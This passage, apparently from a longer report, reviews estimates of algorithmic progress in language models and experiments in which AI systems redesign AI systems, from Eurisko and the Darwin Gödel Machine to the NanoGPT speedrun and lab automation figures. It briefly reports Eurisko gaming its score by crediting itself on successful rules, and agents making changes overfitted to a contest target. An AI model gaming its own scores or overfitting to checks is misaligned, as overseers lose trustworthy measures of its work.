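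Multiplying these gains together exaggerates their combined effect. When the researchers reverted four components at once to approximate an early Transformer, multiplying the individual results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was only 1.33-fold. They suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern system than it did in its original one.

The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this small scale. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for three things they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of cutting text into pieces, and "mixture-of-experts" networks, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. This brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

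They therefore tested whether the gains grow with scale, by training both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for Transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, because they estimate that no model can do better than that on this text. The remaining loss fell with training computation $T$ as follows:

$$\text{LSTM: } 39.7\, T^{-0.067} \qquad\qquad \text{Transformer: } 86.2\, T^{-0.093}$$

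The Transformer's loss falls faster as computation increases. To match a Transformer trained with computation $T$, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to

$$T^{\,0.093/0.067} \approx T^{\,1.39}$$

so the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as $T^{0.39}$. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by about 2.4. Within the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 77 times at the scale of 2017 models. The early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the refinements they tested did little to change how well Transformers scale.

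Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 models gives a total gain of about 3,360 times over an LSTM. Because the gains multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is to count doublings:

| Source of the gain | Size | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and training text | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |

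The middle row reflects a change in the balance between network size and training text, not a change of architecture. Developers had been following a 2020 rule, named after Jared Kaplan, that favoured large networks trained on relatively little text. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that network size and training text should grow equally. The 3.7-fold figure depends on the assumption that developers followed the older rule, which nobody can confirm for many models.

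Training computation grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly a decade, compared with about three and a half for the gains in the table. Measured in orders of magnitude, computation supplied about two thirds of the combined improvement, the switch to Transformers a quarter, and everything else a tenth. But this division is somewhat artificial, because the switch to Transformers would have contributed much less without the extra computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of $10^{16}$ operations, all the algorithmic progress they traced might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better chips over ten years.

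### How firm the extrapolation is

The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Epoch AI objects that an earlier version extrapolated "heroically" across about five orders of magnitude of computation, and the revised version extrapolates nearly as far. Over that range, a small error in the exponents produces a large error in the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the fit at $10^{16}$ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The switch to Transformers and the change in balance still supplied most of the gain in every case, so the estimated shares are more reliable than the total.

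The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. The field spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for one optimiser that was thought to be inferior. Gundlach and colleagues also left out newer kinds of LSTM.

The study's headline total has fallen since the first version, which reviews report as more than 20,000 times. Much of the drop is probably due to an earlier end date. MIT FutureTech's own summary of the study, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, describes an extrapolation to 2025, whereas the revised one stops at 2023. Two more years at the estimated rate of 2.1 times a year would multiply the new total by more than four. The revised total leaves a gap of 6.5 times to the older estimate of 22,000, and better data is one of several things that could fill it.

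### The argument that the progress is mostly in the data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the residual. He compares two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), and says that Qwen3 performs vastly better even though their architecture and training setup are practically identical. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much more closely matched to the abilities people test. It includes large amounts of artificially generated mathematics and code, while Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages.

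Millidge says he offers no detailed evidence and is arguing from experience. As a test, he proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same amount of computation. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran an experiment like this in September 2026 and reported it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined model designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text datasets from the same years, using up to $10^{19}$ operations per run. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

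Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains overlapped, as they did in the ablations. Independent gains would multiply to 44 times, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years.

This result conflicts less with Gundlach and colleagues' than it seems to. Patel and Han's oldest design is GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so their experiment leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. In both studies, better designs after that switch added only a few-fold gain. The studies also used different measures. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict one fixed body of text, which mostly can't show whether other training data would have made a model more useful. Patel and Han measured how well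 models answer questions, where well-chosen data should help more.

Their result may also not hold for large models. They point out that a small network can learn only part of what is in its training data, while a large one can learn nearly all of it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering the training data helped when training used little computation but hurt once it used enough. Patel and Han add that better designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, which a comparison at small scale can't show.

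Epoch AI's review concludes that data and scale both matter, but that neither fully explains the numbers. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the newer model a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. On the other hand, models improved in the year before the review without much growth in training computation. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than designs that need greater scale.

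The data argument supports Hanson and Lenat's view that what a mind knows matters more than adjustments to its architecture. It also suggests that AI could speed up AI progress without redesigning minds. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could have found many of the past improvements in data simply by trying them out.

### A design whose value depends on scale

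Yudkowsky can fairly claim the Transformer as an example of what he meant. It changed how networks process information without adding knowledge or better machines. If the extrapolation is roughly right, it also contributed more than all the other algorithmic improvements Gundlach and colleagues traced combined. Hanson had said that big, lumpy innovations of this kind would influence his view.

But most of the Transformer's value came from a different growth factor, computation. If computation had stayed fixed, switching to the Transformer would have had a level effect, a single gain whose size depended on how much computation a developer already had. Developers were using about four times as much computation each year, so the gain kept growing. Measured against LSTMs, modern mixture-of-experts Transformers become about 63 percent more efficient each year as training runs get larger, even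 if nobody invents anything new. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison their yearly progress is zero. The Transformer therefore produced something like a rate effect, but only for as long as computing power kept growing. This fits Hanson's picture, in which growth factors depend on one another. It also means that a small project would have gained much less from the same discovery than a large company.

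Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger for an AI that improves itself on fixed hardware with an extreme case:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the AI gets more computation, so until then the AI can't benefit from inventing better designs.

They reply that past designs may suit large-scale training only because researchers kept getting more computation. An AI on fixed hardware could look for designs that do more with small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

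The same paper suggests this might work fairly well. The training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, although the target stayed small. Cunningham and colleagues credit this to algorithmic progress. The rate is far higher than Patel and Han found, though the two aren't strictly comparable, because training time also falls when software makes better use of the chips.

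Forethought shows how the dependence on scale can support opposite forecasts. Using the earlier version of the Gundlach study, it compares the 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 with the 155-fold gain developers would have made if they had never used more than $10^{18}$ operations per run. Under that limit, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, and almost all of the gain would have come from the switch to Transformers. This suggests that progress would slow if computation stopped growing. But developers may also find designs at each new scale that nobody could have recognised before, so an AI that began improving itself with far more computation than is used today might find more of them than the record suggests.

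Ho reaches a more definite conclusion, that a software-only explosion is still possible but less likely than he used to think. Estimates of how much research speeds up AI progress usually credit researchers with gains that came partly from larger training runs. Correcting this makes automated research less likely to pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. His higher estimate of the pace of progress makes it more likely to pass, but he thinks this effect is smaller.

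### Few insights or many

In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected the remaining insights into the architecture of thinking to be mostly small. He was right about most of those behind language models, but one outweighed all the others. Most of the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than half, and much of that gain disappeared when they combined the refinements. Mixture-of-experts networks may turn out to be another large insight. Gundlach and colleagues credit them with at most a twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$, with both gains growing at larger scales.

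Efficiency also doesn't fully measure what small insights contribute. A better learning-rate schedule barely reduces the computation a network needs in theory, but Gundlach and colleagues note that it makes training more stable and reliable. Other refinements let models do new things. The original Transformer could in principle read very long texts, but doing so took too much memory to be practical. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a design from 2019 solved the memory problem but somewhat reduced quality, and later designs recovered most of the loss. The Transformer might have been much less useful without such refinements. It is also debatable whether the Transformer was a single insight, since researchers had already used attention in older networks.

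But Yudkowsky's scenario also requires the team that finds a large insight to gain enough from it to reach the next one before its rivals do. The Transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments and grew over several years as training runs got larger, so even a very large insight didn't produce a sudden jump. The advantage also didn't stay with Google, because its researchers published the design and competitors built their own models on it.

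A company, or an AI working for one, might have kept the design secret. Forethought argues that the secret would not have lasted, because the advantage of such a design becomes more obvious as computation grows. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would outperform an LSTM so clearly that someone else would almost certainly have noticed. This is a good argument about rivals with similar amounts of computation, but it doesn't show how long they would take to catch up. A lead of a year or two could matter a great deal if AI research were moving much faster by then.

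The record is also too short to show how many large insights remain. It contains one clear example in eleven years, which people found without help from AI. Hanson's expectation that nearly all the insights would be small looks too strong for architecture. Yudkowsky expected that a large one could put a single project far ahead of the rest of the world, but there has been no example of this so far.

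## What happens when AI systems redesign AI systems

People developed the Transformer and almost all of its later refinements. AI systems now do some of this work, and researchers have let them rewrite scaffolds, network designs and training code. These experiments differ greatly in scale, but the important questions for all of them are how much the redesigned system improved and whether the improvements continued.

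### Programs that rewrite their own rules

Some of the rules of thumb in Lenat's program Eurisko were for writing better rules, and it could revise those too. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of the wargame Traveller, and won. He won again the next year under changed rules. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit, because he had guided Eurisko and sorted its good ideas from its bad ones.

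One of Eurisko's rules raised its own score by adding its name to the list of creators of any rule that had done well. The larger problem was that Eurisko stopped producing useful revisions.

Lenat blamed Eurisko's limits on a lack of knowledge. He and John Seely Brown also argued that small random changes to a program are useful only if its programming language fits the subject closely. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. All three explanations could be true, and we can't tell from one program which mattered most. But if Lenat was right, a self-revising program built on a language model should get further, because the model already contains a great deal of knowledge.

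*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of this kind. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests its changes instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the DGM picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code, but the language model stays the same. The DGM then tests the new agent on programming tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

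The main run lasted 80 rounds over about two weeks. Its score is the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source programs. The second test, Polyglot, has exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Model used in the test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, same two agents | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
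| SWE-bench, same two agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, separate run | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The improvements carried over to models that the DGM hadn't used, so they weren't specific to one model. They also carried over between tests, though unevenly. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, while the one developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench.

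The best evidence about recursion comes from a comparison run in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. Progress continued for longer when the improved agents wrote the modifications. This is some evidence of effective recursion, defined in an earlier section, in which better versions are also better at producing their successors.

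But progress can last longer without accelerating, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether more rounds would have brought further gains. They also started from a deliberately basic agent. The DGM added more precise file editing and multiple attempts at a task, with a second model call to choose the best attempt. With these changes it mostly caught up with human designers, matching the best open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked but not the best commercial ones.

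In Yudkowsky's terms, the DGM also had protected levels. It couldn't retrain its language model or change how it maintained the archive or chose which agent to modify. Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says Hyperagents makes the modification procedure itself editable and credits it with gains in several domains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes two other systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is guided by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants, not by the agent's own score alone. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a task. These systems change more of the scaffold, or change it more cleverly, but they don't change the network's design.

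### Searching for new network designs

In neural architecture search, a program designs neural networks but usually doesn't redesign itself. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google popularised the modern version in 2016, when they trained one network to propose designs for others. They used 800 graphics processors at once, and their best designs rivalled the best human ones on standard tests.

In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared leading methods of searching for neural network designs with picking designs at random from the same set of options. Random search, with a few simple refinements, matched or came close to the leading methods on two standard tests. This is probably because people had already chosen the options well. If nearly every combination of those options makes a decent network, a more sophisticated search can improve little on a random one, and much of the credit for the result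 belongs to the people who chose the options.

A language model can propose any design that it can express in code, so people don't have to list the options in advance. A Chinese research team tried this in July 2025 with ASI-Arch, which they announced as an "AlphaGo moment" for the discovery of architectures. Language-model agents proposed designs, programmed them, trained small networks, and studied the results before trying again. In 1,773 experiments, using about 20,000 hours of processor time, they found 106 designs that the team called state of the art. At $2 an hour, the processor time would have cost about $40,000.

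Several limitations weaken the claim. All the designs are variants of linear attention, a cheaper substitute for the Transformer's attention mechanism, and most of their advantages over earlier variants are small. The largest networks the team tested had a few hundred million weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The score that guided the search depended partly on another language model's rating of each design.

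The team reported that the number of successful designs rose in proportion to the computing power they used, and called this a scaling law for scientific discovery. Each additional hour of computing therefore yielded about as many designs as the last. The language models running the search did not improve as a result of the networks they designed, so there was no feedback loop to speed up discovery.

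### Speeding up the training code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, has helped speed up the training of the AI models it runs on, though this feedback loop is slow. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs automatic tests to score them, and builds on the best versions. One of its targets was the code that trains Gemini. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, cite a 23 percent speed-up of an important training kernel and a better scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power. Google said the faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by about 1 percent.

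AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23 percent faster but cut total training time by only 1 percent, because the kernel is just one of many steps that add up to the total. A 23 percent speedup saves about 19 percent of a step's time, so the kernel must have accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. AlphaEvolve would have to make many improvements of this size in each generation for the feedback loop to have much effect.

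Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried something much smaller in March 2026. His autoresearch project gives an agent one processor and the code for training a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains for about five minutes, keeps the change if the model predicts text better, and tries again. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent.

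Karpathy said that the adjustments were real and that he had missed them when tuning the code by hand, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. The agent corrected settings of the learning algorithm and added a missing multiplier to the attention mechanism. Strictly speaking, the multiplier changes the network's design, but only very slightly.

These successes are hard to interpret because people rarely report failed attempts, so we don't know how many there were. We also don't know how long a skilled person would have taken to find the same improvements, which makes it hard to judge whether the agent was worth its cost.

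### People and agents on the same problem

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that helps with both problems. Contestants start from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight processors. They may change almost anything about the network and its training.

In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records in a contest to train NanoGPT quickly. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by a factor of 3, and new inventions by a factor of 1.6. Measured in doublings of speed, about 55 percent of the progress came from ideas taken directly and only 14 percent from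 new inventions. Changes to the network's design dominated the early records, while work on the optimiser and low-level code became more important later.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that two of them cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, compared with 21 percent for Muon, a learning algorithm that people invented for the contest. One agent also found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged none of the four contributions deep, but points out that most recent human contributions aren't either. Four cases are too few to show a difference between agents and people, and nobody knows how much the agents cost to run or how closely people directed them.

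In July 2026, METR (2026) ran its own agents and introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person only on budgets below this horizon.

METR first estimated how much it costs people to make progress. Two leading contestants said that six of their records, which together improved the time by 9.8 percent, had taken about 140 hours. METR combined this with a language model's estimates of the effort behind other records and settled on 16 hours of work per 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500. It then started six AI models from record 78, which took about 86 seconds, and let each agent spend up to $10,000 over five days.

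GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models made real gains, with expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest improvement, about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1 percent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 60 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes that were too closely fitted to the contest's target, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached that target. Most of what the agents tried was "fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

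The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed cost of a 1 percent improvement by people | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even so, the agents contributed little compared with the people. METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000, and Opus 4.8's horizon in the middle row is a little over 1 percent of that.

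The agents' costs might fall a lot. Their many experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, whereas the two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. One of the contestants said the bottleneck was ideas. METR thinks a better scaffold would make the agents much cheaper but probably wouldn't greatly raise the largest improvement they could find.

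One result is more favourable to a takeoff. While the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1 percent improvement took about the same human effort. In terms of Jones's equation, $\phi$ was close to 1, so improvements weren't getting harder to find. If that were true of AI research in general, even a modest contribution from AI would make progress accelerate. But the result covers only one doubling of speed for one small network, and METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. Most of the figures for hours of human effort are also a language model's guesses.

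### The apple-picking model

An agent can find several improvements in a few days and then almost none. Cunningham and Shetty explain this by comparing the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. A person is slower but can reach the whole tree.

Let $s$ be the share of the apples within the robot's reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ the amounts spent on people and on agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ the rates at which they find unpicked apples. Then

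$$\text{share of apples left} = s\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-s)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The first term represents the low apples, which people and the agent can both pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick. No amount of spending on the agent shrinks the second term.

Suppose the agent can reach 30 percent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as a person with the same budget. With suitable units, each working alone would pick:

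| Money spent | Picked by the agent | Picked by the person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is about $3,400, the budget at which the agent and a person do equally well. But a company with a larger budget would get more from switching to a person after spending about $1,350 on the agent, because by then most of the easy improvements have been made.

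Even if one agent can match a person for a week, two agents may not match two people, because the second looks for the same improvements as the first. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents in March 2026 could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-studied problem before getting stuck.

Agents can be useful without changing the growth rate. If people resume work after an agent has finished and find the same percentage of the remaining improvements per dollar as before, the agent has produced a one-time gain, or level effect. A better model can then find improvements that the earlier one couldn't, which produces another one-time gain. If new models arrive often enough, these gains look like smooth progress, but they stop if the models stop improving.

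For the process to sustain itself, the robot has to grow taller by eating the apples it picks. Suppose that $f$ is the density of apples at the robot's current height and $c$ is how much height it gains per unit of apples. Growing a little taller brings more apples within reach, and eating them makes it taller again. Without further human help, each gain is larger than the last only if

$$c \times f > 1$$

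If the product stays at 0.8, an initial gain of 1 centimetre leads to further gains of 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and the robot never grows more than 5 centimetres in total. If the product stays at 1.2, the gains keep getting larger. The product works like $k$ in Fermi's reactor, except that the density changes as the robot grows, so a robot could grow quickly through a thick part of the tree and then stop below a bare stretch.

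An AI that can redesign itself will therefore take off only if there are enough improvements just beyond its present ability and they make it better at finding the next ones. Nobody knows how close together these improvements are.

The model leaves out some things that would help agents. People may work much faster with an agent's assistance, and a human discovery can create new, easy improvements for agents to find. Cunningham and Shetty present the self-improving version only as a proof of concept. The NanoGPT results also don't fit the simple version perfectly. The older AI models levelled off early, as it predicts. The newest ones had diminishing returns but kept improving, with each doubling of spending adding a roughly similar gain even when spending reached thousands of dollars.

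The model explains a result that otherwise looks very different. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each new Claude model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

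A 52-fold gain and a 1.5 percent gain are compatible because Anthropic's code still had many easy improvements left, while contestants had already improved the NanoGPT code 78 times. Anthropic warns that its result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a speed-up of real training. Still, Claude got much better at this kind of work in a year, going from a 3-fold gain to a 52-fold gain. These figures are self-reported, and we can't infer from them how much each model helped to improve the next.

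### Whole laboratories

Companies also report how much of their research AI now does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduces an index based on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI takes no part in the work, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

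Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. At level 3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at that level or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

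Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The change in six months is striking, but Anthropic calculated the index from its own internal messages and documents and used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. Even if the 26 percent were a share of total research time and Claude's part now took no time, the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

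Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate is of individual output, which can rise much faster than the pace of research if experiments take as long as before.

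Anthropic has already met another bottleneck, because people couldn't review code fast enough as Claude wrote more of it. The company also has far more ideas for new projects than it can pursue.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own systems. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

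Anthropic tested whether Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in research. It collected 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher's next step had turned out to be a detour, and asked Claude what to do next, showing it only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's step was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

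Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, although the judge was itself a Claude model.

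The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's technical report on a model it released in September 2026, finds no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. This counts against a dramatic reading of these numbers. It is compatible with METR's later conclusion that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If progress became 1.6 times as fast and AI supplied two thirds of the increase, AI would have caused most of the speed-up without coming close to doubling the pace. The system card is also a company's assessment of itself, but Anthropic had less to gain commercially from this finding.

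### Cheap tests and costly tests

Almost all of these gains come from problems where an agent can quickly find out whether a change worked. It can test a scaffold by counting the programming tasks the scaffold solves, and a kernel by checking that it gives the same answers in less time. An agent can therefore make progress even when most of its changes fail, as about 97 percent of the changes by Karpathy's agent did.

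Developers can't run this many trials with full-size training. A series of 700 five-minute trials takes about two and a half days, but 700 three-month training runs would take 175 years, or an enormous number of chips to run them side by side. Even in the NanoGPT contest, judging a solution takes many runs, because training times vary by chance. METR ran each promising solution at least 40 times to confirm gains of around 1 percent. Developers can't do that with a leading model, since training one may, according to METR, cost millions of dollars before anyone can tell how well a new method works.

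Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to do well at improving prompts and scaffolds and less well at pretraining, where they think more of the possible improvements are out of reach. An agent could test a new network design on small models first, as people do, but small tests can mislead it about the designs that matter most. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so an agent that compared them only at small sizes would have badly underestimated the Transformer. An automatic search could also accumulate designs that work well only in small networks.

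Anthropic ran into a similar problem outside architecture. In April 2026 it asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open question in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But Anthropic says the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

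Anthropic doubts that a lack of big ideas would hold AI back much. It argues that insights such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. This is close to Hanson's view that progress consists mostly of small improvements. Agents that automate these improvements could speed up AI research considerably without finding a new architecture. But Anthropic also acknowledges that today's methods may stall, and that further progress might then require a replacement for the Transformer.

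The computing power needed for testing doesn't put every deep change out of an agent's reach. Muon, for example, changed the learning algorithm, so it counts as a change of architecture in the sense of the foom debate. Its inventors could test it in training runs of about half an hour on eight processors. Developers later used it in far larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. An agent with the same equipment could in principle have found it. Agents in the contest have had much the same processors as the human contestants, and sometimes more, but have so far produced nothing comparable.
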